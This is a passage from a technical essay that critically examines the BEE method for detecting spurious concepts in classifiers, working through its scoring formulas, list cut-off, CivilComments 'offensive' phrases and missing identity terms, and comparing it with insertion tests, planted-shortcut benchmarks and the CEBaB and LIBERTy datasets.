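| Second | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the paper's form, a phrase scores high for a class if it is much closer to that class than to the class it resembles least. The phrase in the table would therefore rank high for both the first and second classes, although it hardly distinguishes between them. It gets almost no credit for either class in the blog's form, where a phrase scores high for setting one class apart from all the others.

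The blog post describes a suspicious concept as one that is "uniquely similar" to a class, which fits only the second formula. The paper's stated aim is also to find concepts specific to one class, but its formula can't ensure this. On ImageNet, *osprey* scores 0.27 for "bald eagle". It might score almost as high for other birds of prey, since the formula compares each of them with whichever of the 1,000 classes is least like an osprey.

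There is still good reason to prefer the paper's form for some purposes. If a classifier associated *harbour* with several kinds of boat, the word could mislead it in photographs of any of them. The blog's form would give *harbour* a low score for each kind because the others are close rivals, so a real shortcut might go unnoticed. The paper's form would list *harbour* under every kind of boat.

The number of classes also affects the size of the paper's scores. The lowest of 1,000 similarities is usually much lower than the lower of two. This probably helps explain why top scores are often around 0.3 on ImageNet but only about 0.06 to 0.14 for the two bird classes and "non-blonde hair". So a score of 0.05 in a two-class task is not necessarily weaker evidence than 0.25 on ImageNet.

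### A phrase read as a whole comment

For a text classifier with two classes, the score has a much simpler meaning than its derivation from the weights suggests. Suppose that someone posted a candidate phrase, and nothing else, as a comment. The margin in favour of "offensive" would be:

$$\text{margin}(c) = \tau \, w_{\text{off}} \cdot M(c) - \tau \, w_{\text{non}} \cdot M(c) = \tau (a-b)$$

Dividing by the scaling factor *τ*, often called the temperature, leaves *a* − *b*. A positive class-neutral score is therefore the classifier's margin on the phrase read alone, divided by the temperature. With a temperature of 100, scores convert as follows:

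| Class-neutral score | Margin | Probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 99.3% |

This equivalence holds under two conditions. The first is that phrase embeddings have length one. The classifier rescales every comment's embedding to length one, so if BEE left a phrase's embedding at length two, the phrase's score would be twice what the classifier's margin on it implies. Păduraru and colleagues meet this condition, since they state that "all the vectors we use are normalized".

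The second condition is that the probe has no bias term, a constant that a classifier adds to a class's logit regardless of the text. The paper doesn't mention one. Its algorithm trains only the class weights, starts them from the embeddings of the class names and multiplies them by the phrase embeddings. However, the logit formula in the blog post includes a bias *b_k* for each class. That may be just the textbook formula for a linear classifier, but it leaves some doubt about whether the researchers' probe had a bias term.

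In a two-class task, a bias would shift every phrase's margin by the same amount, so it would not change the ranking of phrases, but it would move the point in the ranking where the margin is zero. If the biases favoured "non-offensive" by 1, a phrase with a score of 0.005 would have a margin of −0.5, and the classifier would label it "non-offensive" even though it appeared on the list for the other class.

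For CivilComments, anyone can reproduce BEE's ranking by submitting each of the 587 phrases to the classifier separately and sorting them by the result. This requires no access to the weights, because a program can calculate the margin from the probability. Gardner and colleagues did something very similar when they gave trained models single words with no other text.

Păduraru and colleagues present the focus on weights as the main advance over methods that analyse a model's predictions. This makes a real difference for photographs, because an image classifier can't take the word *firefighter* as input. CLIP, the model they use for images, embeds text and pictures in the same space, so they can compare the word with the weights without a picture. With a text classifier, the phrase is a valid input, and analysing the weights gives the same answer as looking at the model's prediction for it.

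Because of this equivalence, a positive score means that the classifier would label the phrase "offensive" if it were the whole comment. The score doesn't give the effect of adding the phrase to a longer comment, because mGTE, unlike a bag-of-words regression, represents each word in context. For example, *troll* might have quite different effects in "you are a troll" and "please stop calling people trolls".

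The researchers assume that a text's embedding is more similar to a phrase's embedding if the text contains the phrase. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that adding an offensive phrase to a text raises the margin for "offensive". Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the first raised that margin while the second had no effect. A mildly offensive phrase is at (0.60, 0.80) and a very offensive comment is at (0.80, 0.60), so their similarity is 0.96. Adding the phrase moves the comment to about (0.70, 0.71). The similarity rises to 0.99, as the assumption requires, but the first number falls, and so does the margin.

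In this example, the phrase lowers the comment's margin because the comment was more offensive than the phrase. The same phrase could raise the margin of a polite comment. Measuring how often each effect occurs requires inserting phrases into real comments and rerunning the classifier.

### Where the list stops

After scoring the phrases, the program decides how many to keep. It discards scores of zero, sorts the rest from highest to lowest and smooths them by averaging each run of *r* neighbouring scores. It then draws a straight line that falls from the first smoothed score to the last and looks for the rank at which the scores are furthest below the line:

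$$m = \lfloor r/2 \rfloor + \arg\max_i \left( \bar{s}_1 - i\,\frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_p}{p-1} - \bar{s}_i \right)$$

Here *s̄_i* is the smoothed score at rank *i*, *p* is the number of smoothed scores, and *m* is the number of phrases to keep. The term ⌊*r*/2⌋ is half the window size, rounded down, and corrects for the smoothing. The formula is meant to find the bend where scores stop dropping steeply and level off into a long, flat tail.

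A window of 1 leaves the scores 0.10, 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 unsmoothed. The line falls by (0.10 − 0.01)/4, or 0.0225, at each rank.

| Rank | Score | Line | Line minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0775 | −0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0550 | −0.0350 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0325 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | −0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.0125 | −0.0225 |

The last column is highest at rank 3, so the program keeps three phrases. A reader might have stopped after two, since the big drop comes between the second and third scores, but the rule includes the first phrase after the drop. (The formula's line starts one step too low to pass through the first score. This lowers every number in the last column by 0.0225 and doesn't affect which is highest.)

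The window size can change the result. With a window of 3, the smoothed scores are 0.073, 0.047 and 0.020. These lie on a straight line with no bend, so all three ranks tie, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first rank would keep two phrases.

The cut-off also depends on phrases that score too low to make the list. If YAKE had supplied 15 more candidates, each with a score of 0.006, the line would fall more gently and the program would keep five phrases, without any change to the original five. The rule finds a bend in the scores but doesn't test whether the phrases above it matter. If every score were divided by 1,000, the program would still keep the same phrases, even though none of them would then have a noticeable effect on the classifier.

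Păduraru and colleagues tested the cut-off by using the listed concepts in a classifier that requires no training. The classifier compares each comment with prompts such as "an offensive comment about hypocrisy" and chooses the class with the most similar prompt. In the group of comments where it did worst, its accuracy was 53.2% with the automatic cut-off, 48.8% with the top 20% of candidates and 46.9% with the top 30. They attribute the difference to extra concepts adding noise to the prompts. The automatic cut-off also gave the highest worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, so it seems a sensible default. But the experiment compares whole lists, and a phrase just above the cut-off may matter no more than one just below it.

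### What "class-neutral" means

Păduraru and colleagues describe class-neutral concepts as "causally unrelated to a class" and therefore not needed to recognise it. Their example for land birds is a forest in the background, because the bird would be the same species anywhere else.

A phrase is class-neutral if it contains no part of a class name, no broader or narrower term that WordNet lists for a class, and nothing else that Llama identified as an instance of a class. Because the filters compare wording, they can't establish that a phrase is causally unrelated to a class. The result is close to what the researchers intend for birds, since *forest* passes and *pelican* doesn't, but not for comments, where *troll* passed although it is usually an insult.

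The researchers acknowledge that filtering too much might remove genuine spurious correlations and leave few or only trivial ones. They write that they did not observe this, because BEE kept finding new and meaningful shortcuts, particularly on ImageNet. This shows that some useful phrases survived the filters, but someone would have to read the discarded phrases to find out how many useful ones were lost. The ImageNet results also provide little evidence about Llama's part in the filtering, because the researchers filtered those phrases with WordNet alone.

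If too little is filtered out, phrases related to a class might remain, and BEE would wrongly report them as spurious. Păduraru and colleagues reply that their experiments did not show this happening at scale, and that the listed concepts consistently made models less reliable, "confirming their spurious nature".

This reply is unconvincing for comments. It shows that the concepts affect the model, but a concept that belongs to the class would too. Adding an insult to a polite comment makes the comment more offensive, so any good classifier would raise its score for "offensive". The argument works better for photographs. A picture of firefighters and a peacock contains no fire engine, so a classifier that labels it "fire engine" is wrong.

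The filters have a great deal of influence over the list because they decide which phrases get a score and sometimes shorten them first, though they can't change the score of a given phrase. The researchers argue that this influence is limited, since the filters only select candidates and the main evidence comes from comparing phrases with the weights. When they replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 on Waterbirds and repeated the prompt experiment, accuracy in the worst group changed only from 50.3% to 49.5%. This suggests that the choice of language model matters little for that purpose, at least when the classes are kinds of bird.

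A few people could easily check the filter on CivilComments by reading the 587 candidates and marking those that bear on whether a comment is offensive. Until someone does, "class-neutral" is best understood as describing how the phrases were filtered, and a high score as a sign that the classifier responds to a phrase, whether or not it should.

### Relying on a linear probe

BEE explains a linear probe, but companies often use full fine-tuning, which also adjusts the embedding model. Readers might then learn little about a website's classifier from the weights of a probe.

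Păduraru and colleagues reply that the probe is a "transparent diagnostic lens" and that the spurious features it reveals persist after full fine-tuning and carry over to other models. Their broadest evidence comes from ImageNet, where concepts from BEE's lists also misled many classifiers that other researchers had trained. A shortcut in the data would explain this, since any model trained on the same photographs could learn it. The ImageNet result is weaker support for a ranking of phrases, because two classifiers can share a shortcut and still respond to it very differently.

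They acknowledge that a probe can also miss shortcuts, because it can learn only from what the embedding preserves. They note that an embedding that captures meaning may lose low-level details such as individual pixels. In comments, the equivalent might be capital letters or repeated exclamation marks. A fully fine-tuned classifier could learn to treat these as signs of offence, but a probe's weights would not reflect them if its embeddings left them out.

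For text, at least, anyone can check whether a probe's ranking carries over to another classifier. Each score is a margin on a short text, so the check only requires running the same 587 phrases through the other classifier and comparing the two rankings.

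## What does the "offensive" list show?

BEE kept 49 of the 587 candidate phrases for CivilComments, seven for "offensive" and 42 for "non-offensive". *ConceptDrift* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024), which used an earlier name for the method, had already listed phrases for both classes. The table below shows all seven "offensive" phrases and the top ten "non-offensive" ones, with scores from the final version of their paper.

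| Rank | "Offensive" | Score | Probability of "offensive" | "Non-offensive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hypocrisy | 0.0468 | 99.1% | allowing | 0.0734 |
| 2 | troll | 0.0359 | 97.3% | work | 0.0698 |
| 3 | silly | 0.0295 | 95.0% | made | 0.0691 |
| 4 | hate | 0.0137 | 79.7% | talk | 0.0686 |
| 5 | silly how do you study | 0.0033 | 58.1% | none are needed | 0.0672 |
| 6 | spite | 0.0026 | 56.6% | check | 0.0666 |
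| 7 | kid you have the absolute | 0.0016 | 54.0% | helping keep the present | 0.0653 |
| 8 | | | | policy | 0.0634 |
| 9 | | | | campaign | 0.0633 |
| 10 | | | | involved in the first place | 0.0632 |

Each probability is for the phrase posted as a whole comment, and assumes a temperature of 100, embeddings of length one and a probe without a bias term. Under those conditions, the classifier would almost certainly label *hypocrisy* offensive, while the last entry has a roughly even chance of getting that label.

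All 42 "non-offensive" entries score higher than *hypocrisy*. The lowest, *attempt*, scores 0.0568. Because the two lists share a scale, the classifier favours "non-offensive" for *attempt* more strongly than it favours "offensive" for any phrase on the "offensive" list.

Small differences in score probably mean little. *Allowing* scores 0.0734 and *allowed* scores 0.0621. The gap between these two forms of one verb is 0.011, which is almost as large as the score of *hate* and several times the scores of the last three "offensive" entries. It would be unwise to interpret the order of those three, or even their signs.

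The list also happens to include *silly* both alone and in a longer phrase. *Silly* scores 0.0295 by itself, but "silly how do you study" scores 0.0033, so four ordinary words reduce the margin from 3.0 to 0.3 and the probability from 95% to 58%. A word can therefore secure the label when it is the entire comment without being globally sufficient, since a few more words may outweigh it, and real comments are usually much longer than five words.

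### Why the list is so short

The list is in descending order, so none of the other 580 candidates can have scored more than 0.0016 for "offensive". This means the classifier would give none of them a probability above 54%.

The number of candidates that scored above zero is less certain. If only these seven did, the cut-off rule would have kept only four or five of them, for any smoothing window from one to six. Either other phrases had tiny positive scores, which would have moved the cut-off down, or there were too few scores for the smoothing window and the program kept them all. In both cases, "offensive" has very few strong phrases.

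One likely reason is that "non-offensive" is a catch-all class. Its list includes words such as *made*, *new*, *close* and *rest*, which have nothing in common except that they aren't insults. A class defined by the absence of something tends to attract any phrase unrelated to the subject. CelebA, where the classes are "blonde hair" and "non-blonde hair", shows a more extreme version of this pattern. Even the top phrase for "blonde hair" had a negative score, so all 280 candidates leaned towards "non-blonde hair". In Waterbirds, where both classes are kinds of bird, the two lists are about equally long and have clear themes, forests for land birds and water for waterbirds.

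The small number of offensive comments in the dataset is a less likely reason. The researchers weighted the classes equally in training, so training did not favour "non-offensive" merely because it was more common.

Another likely reason is that the classifier never scored strong insults. *Stupid* and *idiot* are not on the list. If either had been a candidate, the classifier would have had to give it a probability of 54% or less, while giving *silly* 95%. That would be very strange for a classifier trained on toxicity ratings. It is much more plausible that YAKE didn't select these words or that the filters removed them.

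Obscenities, threats and sexual language are missing too, probably for the same reasons. The list therefore shows only that mild personal criticism was the most offensive material left among the candidates, not that the classifier mainly labels such criticism as offensive.

The catch-all class also makes zero a poor baseline for "no effect", because ordinary words such as *people* (0.0572 for "non-offensive") score far from zero. The margin for *hypocrisy* is 4.7 and the margin for *people* is −5.7, a difference of more than 10 points. A phrase with a margin of −1 would be on neither list, because its score for "offensive" would be negative and its score for "non-offensive" would be far below the cut-off. Yet as a whole comment it would be nearly 5 points closer to "offensive" than *people* is, so replacing an ordinary word with it might well push a comment towards the label. A list of phrases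 with positive scores for "offensive" can therefore leave out many that lean towards the label relative to ordinary language.

### Are these words neutral?

The filters passed all seven phrases as class-neutral, including *troll*. TensorFlow, a machine learning library that distributes CivilComments, lists seven basic labels for the dataset: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. *Troll* is usually an insult, so it is an example of what the raters were looking for.

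*Hate* is harder to classify because whether it is offensive depends largely on what follows it. "I hate Mondays" is harmless, but "I hate people like you" is not. The word is still relevant, so a probability of 80% may be reasonable when the word is the classifier's only input.

These words survived partly because of how the user described the classes to Llama. In the code that Păduraru and colleagues released, the user writes that description. A description that mentioned insults would probably have removed *troll* and perhaps *silly*, while one limited to obscene language might have kept both. *Spite* and *hypocrisy* would likely survive either version, since they name a motive and a fault rather than insulting anyone directly.

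*Hypocrisy* is the most useful entry for someone checking the classifier. People who comment on the news often accuse politicians of hypocrisy, and a site that removed such comments would be suppressing ordinary political criticism. A probability of 99% for the bare noun is a good reason to check how the classifier treats comments that contain it. *Silly* raises a similar concern, since people use it about ideas and rules as well as about each other. The list is not ordered by how suspect the entries are, since *troll* ranks above *silly* but gives much less reason to suspect a mistake.

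The developers' blog post, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, describes the output cautiously enough to cover all this. It calls the list a shortlist of "suspicious concepts" and recommends that users insert the top ones into inputs, count how many predictions flip, and search the dataset for the reason a concept goes with a class. That is a sensible way to treat *hypocrisy*. "Suspicious concept" is a weaker description than "spurious correlation", which implies that someone has already established that the word is irrelevant to the label.

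Two of the seven entries, "Silly how do you study" and "kid you have the absolute", are fragments of sentences. Both are five words long, the maximum the researchers set for YAKE, which explains why the second breaks off before its noun. The "non-offensive" list has more fragments, including "latest news about the origin" and "passage seems to in reflection".

Such specific wording probably occurs in very few comments, perhaps only one. A phrase that occurs once can't be a meaningful correlation in the data, but it still gets a score because BEE can compare the weights with the embedding of any text. The first fragment is presumably on the list because of *silly*. The second may be there because *kid you* sounds like the start of a put-down, but its score is so close to zero that it may not need an explanation.

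### The missing identity terms

No entry on either list names an identity group, which is surprising because the link between identity terms and toxicity is the best-known fault of classifiers trained on CivilComments. Nejadgholi and colleagues found it in a RoBERTa model. Identity terms are also the kind of term BEE should find, since naming a group has no bearing on whether a comment is offensive.

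A rough calculation suggests how high such a term might rank. Borkan and colleagues' figures put the toxic share at 28.4% for comments that mention homosexuality, and the balanced training counts each offensive comment about 11.5 times. A classifier that knew only that a comment mentioned homosexuality should then arrive at this margin:

$$\log\frac{0.284 \times 11.5}{0.716} \approx 1.5$$

Dividing by the temperature gives a score of 0.015, just above that of *hate*. For comments that mention women, 13.7% of which are toxic, the same calculation gives about 0.006, which would rank fifth. These scores are not predictions, because the percentages come from a subset that is not a random sample, and the embedding of the word *gay* may differ greatly from that of a comment that mentions gay people. But they make it hard to dismiss the absence of identity terms as expected.

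The absence of identity terms from the list could have arisen at any stage of the process. YAKE supplied so few phrases that it may have missed every identity term. If YAKE did extract *gay* or *Muslim*, Llama may have removed it. A description of the "offensive" class that mentioned attacks on minorities, for instance, could lead a language model to treat the names of those minorities as part of the concept.

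The remaining possibility is that identity terms were candidates and the probe scored them at or below 0.0016. The probe may have no such bias, or the poor baseline may be hiding it. For example, *gay* could have a margin of −1 when ordinary words are at −5. The probe would then respond to the word much as other classifiers do, but neither list would show it.

The calculation above suggests that extraction or filtering is slightly more likely to be the cause. Anyone with the trained probe could test this in a few minutes by submitting a dozen identity terms as comments, along with a dozen ordinary nouns for comparison. Until someone does, the list is not evidence that this classifier treats identity groups fairly.

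### Testing the phrases in prompts

The researchers' main evidence for the CivilComments lists comes from the same zero-shot classifier they used to test the cut-off. This classifier needs no training. Its simple version compares each comment with only the two class names, as the probe does before training.

The researchers then replaced the class names with longer prompts of the form "an offensive comment about hypocrisy". Păduraru and colleagues write one prompt for each combination of a class and a listed phrase, and they give both classes the phrases from both lists. With 49 phrases, that makes 98 prompts, including "a non-offensive comment about hypocrisy" and "an offensive comment about policy". The comment gets the label of the most similar prompt:

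$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k} \; \max_{c \in C} \; M(x) \cdot M(p_{k,c})$$

Here *C* is the set of listed phrases, *p_k,c* is the prompt that combines class *k* with phrase *c*, and *M* gives the embedding of a text.

The longer prompts might help with a comment that politely accuses the mayor of hypocrisy. Suppose the comment has a similarity of 0.50 to "offensive" and 0.48 to "non-offensive", because hypocrisy is related to offence. The simple version flags it. With the longer prompts, the similarities might be 0.66 to "an offensive comment about hypocrisy" and 0.68 to "a non-offensive comment about hypocrisy". Both prompts now match the subject, so the comparison depends more on tone, and the comment is not flagged.

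The longer prompts raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.1% to 53.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing, and lowered average accuracy from 80.2% to 71.0%. (*ConceptDrift* had put the starting average at 83.4%, which would make the fall larger.) If 8% of the test comments are offensive, as in the full dataset, mistakes on those comments alone could not lower the average by 9 points, so the classifier must have flagged many more harmless comments with the new prompts.

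There may be a simpler explanation. If the worst group consists of offensive comments that the simple version missed, then any change that made the system more likely to label comments "offensive" would raise accuracy on that group and lower average accuracy. Lowering the threshold for the label would do this without any list of phrases. Separate accuracy figures for offensive and harmless comments would show whether the prompts did anything more.

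The comparison also changes two things at once. The simple version uses a bare class name, while the new one uses a whole phrase about a comment, with a subject chosen by BEE. Prompts such as "an offensive comment", or the same 98 prompts with randomly chosen subjects, would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of BEE's choices. The researchers' tests of other cut-offs can't separate them. For instance, the top 30 phrases for each class still include all seven "offensive" entries and 30 of the 42 "non-offensive" ones.

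The evidence that the phrases themselves matter is better for photographs. On Waterbirds, prompts that used all the listed phrases for both classes gave 50.3% accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy fell to 16.7% when each class got only the phrases from its own list, so that the prompts described waterbirds on water and land birds in forests. It was 34.7% when each class got only the other's phrases, about the same as with no phrases (35.2%). The prompts work when both classes get the same subjects, as the mayor example would suggest. No comparable evidence exists for comments, and Păduraru and colleagues tested rival methods' phrases on the photographs but not on CivilComments.

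Even a clean result would be indirect evidence about the trained classifier, since the prompts don't use its weights. The probe only chooses the phrases, and a different program uses them to classify comments. If *hypocrisy* makes a good prompt, that shows something about how mGTE represents comments on that subject. The probe works with the same embeddings, so it may well have the same weakness, but the accuracy would have been the same if a person had chosen those phrases.

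The result is even weaker evidence about the seven "offensive" phrases, because 42 of the 49 subjects came from the other list. Running the experiment with only those seven, and again with only the 42, would show which list produced the gain. The researchers also retrained a probe with a penalty for responding to listed phrases. That experiment bears more directly on the weights, but according to the instructions Păduraru and colleagues published with their code, it requires new lists from a probe trained on a restricted set of comments.

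## Do the top-ranked words change the classifier's decisions?

BEE scored *hypocrisy* on its own, by comparing it with the classifier's weights. To find out whether the word changes decisions about real comments, someone has to edit comments and rerun the classifier. There are several ways to do this, and each can make a word look more or less important than it is.

### Ways to edit a text

| Test | Original comment | Edited comment |
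|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The mayor raised parking fees again. | The mayor raised parking fees again. Such hypocrisy. |
| Deletion | The mayor's hypocrisy about parking is no surprise. | The mayor's about parking is no surprise. |
| Matched swap | The mayor's hypocrisy about parking is no surprise. | The mayor's caution about parking is no surprise. |
| Rewrite | The mayor's hypocrisy about parking is no surprise. | The mayor follows the parking rules, which is no surprise. |

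Insertion keeps every original word, so any change in the margin must come from the added text. But adding "Such hypocrisy" also makes the comment longer and turns it into a complaint, so "Such bureaucracy" might raise the margin just as much. A control phrase separates the effect of the word itself from these other effects. Mor and colleagues used *usual* as the control when they tested *small* in spam reviews.

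Deleting a word leaves the other words unchanged but often makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with a matched word avoids this, but the replacement can affect the margin too. For example, *caution* might lower the margin because it sounds like praise. Trying several replacements reduces this problem.

Rewriting a comment can remove an idea that no single word expresses, and the result can read naturally, but it also changes other words. The rewritten comment above contains *follows* and *rules*, which could affect the classifier for reasons unrelated to hypocrisy.

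The number of labels that flip depends on which comments are tested as well as on the edit. If a phrase raised every margin by 1, only comments with margins between −1 and 0 would get a new label. The same phrase could change many decisions on a site with many borderline comments and almost none on a site with few, so a good test reports both the change in margin and the number of labels that flip.

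### BEE's insertion tests

Păduraru and colleagues added "chest examination" to every chest X-ray note. Recall, the share of notes of one kind that the classifier labels correctly, then rose by 2.1% for "no finding" and fell by 2.2% for "finding", as expected from BEE's ranking.

If these figures are percentage points, the average of the two recalls fell by only 0.05 points. The phrase made the classifier slightly more likely to return "no finding" for both sick and healthy patients, much as a small change in its threshold would. The researchers report no control phrase, such as "patient appointment", so it is unclear how much of the shift came from these two words.

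The classifier labelled the invented sentence about signs of disease "no finding", but it may have responded to the absence of a disease name rather than to the listed phrases. Notes with a finding usually name a disease, and this sentence doesn't.

The effects are far larger for photographs. The classifier is a linear probe on CLIP embeddings, trained on ImageNet. For each prompt, the researchers used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures and checked them by hand. The last column gives the share of pictures that received the label BEE had tied to the added concept. This share was zero before the concept was added.

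| Correct class | Added to the picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Label tied to the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The generator drew a new picture instead of adding firemen to an existing one, so these are not strictly insertions, and the bird may be smaller or partly hidden in the second set. There was also no control set, such as one with chefs and a peafowl. But a hidden bird should lead to many different mistakes, and nearly all the mistakes here were "fire truck". The evidence is weaker for the Bernese mountain dog, where accuracy fell by 89 points and "American lobster" accounts for only 37 of them. ImageNet also has a class for carbonara, so some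 of the other labels may have correctly named the pasta.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the pictures. The researchers repeated the peafowl test with 40 pictures from ChatGPT-4o, half of which included a firefighter. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. This drop was much smaller than with the first generator, but the wrong label was again always "fire truck".

The effect also depends on the classifier. On the original pictures of firemen and a peafowl, the accuracy of other ImageNet classifiers ranged from 4.6% to 99.7%. Two versions of ResNet-50 scored 30.1% and 80.1%. So firemen mislead many classifiers, but a list made from one classifier is little help in predicting how badly they will mislead another.

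Several differences could explain why firemen lowered accuracy by 95 points and "chest examination" by only about two. Firemen probably fill a good part of the picture, while two words are a small part of a medical note. Notes about sick patients also tend to name the disease, which is strong evidence for the correct label. The researchers also picked their three picture examples from lists for 1,000 classes, presumably because the effects were striking. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much a typical listed phrase affects accuracy.

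Păduraru and colleagues report no insertion test for *hypocrisy* or any other phrase on the "offensive" list. Their evidence for comments comes from prompts and from retraining a probe, neither of which involves editing a comment. The X-ray notes are the closest comparison because that classifier also uses mGTE embeddings. A 2% effect would still matter on a large site, where it could mean 20,000 wrong decisions per million comments, but the effect of *hypocrisy* could easily be larger or smaller.

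### Planted shortcuts

Editing real texts can show that a listed word affects the classifier, but not that the list left out a more important one. To detect omissions, researchers need to know in advance which words matter. They can plant a word that decides the label, train a model on the altered data, and check whether a ranking method finds the word.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film reviews and with Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They made up tokens that occurred nowhere in the data and inserted them into copies of real texts. The tokens alone determined each copy's label. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

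In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if a particular second token was also present. In the third version, two tokens were always present and their order determined the label. This resembles real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the number means little without the words around it.

The researchers then confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. Models trained on the altered data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing these tokens, while models trained on the original data were right on 50%, the same as guessing.

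Each method ranked the words in each text, and its score is the share of top places that went to planted tokens. Only the first place counts for the single token, and the first two count for the pairs. The table gives the results on the Wikipedia comments for BERT and an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads a text in sequence). Both gradient methods use the gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding, which measures how fast the output changes as the embedding changes. One takes the gradient's length, and the other multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

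| Model | Method | Single token | Token with a second token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient × embedding | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| BERT | LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gradient length is almost perfect for BERT but poor for the LSTM, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding reverses this. LIME finds a single token in both models but often misses half of a pair. Its score for a single token in BERT dropped from 0.98 to 0.67 when it used 100 altered copies of each text instead of 1,000. LIME also did worse on average when it deleted words than when it replaced them with an unknown-word marker, which fits the worry that deleting words leaves broken sentences.

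These scores may understate how well a global list would do. A token that ranks first in 41% of texts could still top the combined list, because the other first places might be spread across hundreds of different words. But a planted token is easy to find because it decides the label every time, whereas a word like *hypocrisy* may only change the margin slightly. Gradient length is also never negative, so it can identify a token without showing which label the token favours.

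### When nobody knows what to look for

Bastings and colleagues looked for tokens they had planted themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user does not know what the shortcut is. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

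To check that a model relied on the planted signal, they used a form of insertion test:

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\left(\hat{y}(x + s) = j \mid \hat{y}(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here *ŷ(x)* is the model's label for image *x*, *x + s* is the same image with the signal added, and *j* is the class paired with the signal in training. The score is the chance that adding the signal switches an image to that class. The researchers counted a model as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if no signal scored above 0.1 for any class.

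On this scale, BEE's result for firemen on the peafowl pictures would be about 0.93. Its result for "chest examination" would be about 0.04 if the two kinds of note were equally common and the classifier labelled 90% of each correctly. By this standard, the X-ray classifier would count as normal for that phrase.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four methods that highlight parts of an image, along with TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew of a visible signal, the highlighting methods and TCAV could detect it, but they did less well with the blur. The highlighting methods also pointed to signals when applied to normal models that did not use them. When the researchers compared explanations for images without the signal, as a user who didn't know about it would have to, no method reliably distinguished models that used the signal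 from normal ones.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. None of the explanations helped people detect the problem if they had not heard about possible spurious signals. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to compare explanations and argues that some may detect unknown signals.

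BEE avoids part of this problem because it draws its candidates from the data, so the user doesn't have to think of firemen first. But the user will still miss any phrase that YAKE didn't extract, just as they would miss a hospital tag they didn't know about.

### Reviews rewritten by people

Planted signals have known effects, but they have little in common with a concept such as rudeness, which people can express in many ways. To measure the effects of such concepts, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews for *CEBaB*. The workers changed what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and tried to leave everything else as it was. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, based on 2,299 original reviews.

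Five people then rated each text from one to five stars and marked whether it was positive, negative or silent about each aspect. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the rewrite had achieved its goal. The effect of a change on a classifier *N* is the difference between its outputs for the two versions:

$$\mathrm{Effect} = N(x_{\text{rewritten}}) - N(x_{\text{original}})$$

The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect went from negative to positive.

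| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The classifier ranks the four aspects in the same order as people do, and Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. But the classifier reacts about 45% more strongly than people to a change in service and 37% more strongly to a change in ambiance, differences that a ranked list would not show.

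They then checked whether explanation methods could predict the measured effects without seeing the rewrites. One of their measures compares only the direction of an effect across the five star ratings. It gives 0 for a perfect match and 1 for predictions unrelated to the true effect. Random predictions and TCAV both scored 1.00, and ConceptSHAP scored 1.11.

A simple baseline scored 0.61, where lower is better. It finds another real review that matches the target on all four aspects, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. Only INLP, which removes a concept from the classifier's internal vectors, did better, at 0.59.

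TCAV's failure is partly due to how the researchers used it. They trained the direction for food to separate reviews that mention food from reviews that do not, so praise and complaints were on the same side. They also gave TCAV no information about whether the food had become better or worse, and no method could predict which way a change would go without that. Nejadgholi and colleagues had a similar problem when they mixed very negative and very positive words in one concept. A direction for "bad food" might have done much better.

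The rewrites are not perfect either. One worker, asked to make a review negative about noise, changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant". The review's rating fell from three stars to one, but the rewrite had also removed the mention of a hotel. When two workers made the same change to the same review, the resulting ratings usually differed by no more than one star, but even a one-star difference is large compared with an average effect of 0.72.

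### Concepts that change together

People who edit a review try to change one concept, but concepts often change together in real life. For example, a person with a different education would probably also have had different jobs. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built datasets that account for this. They specified how concepts influence each other, drew a value for each concept, and had GPT-4o write texts to match those values. The generated texts are interviews with nurses about violence at work, posts by patients about their symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

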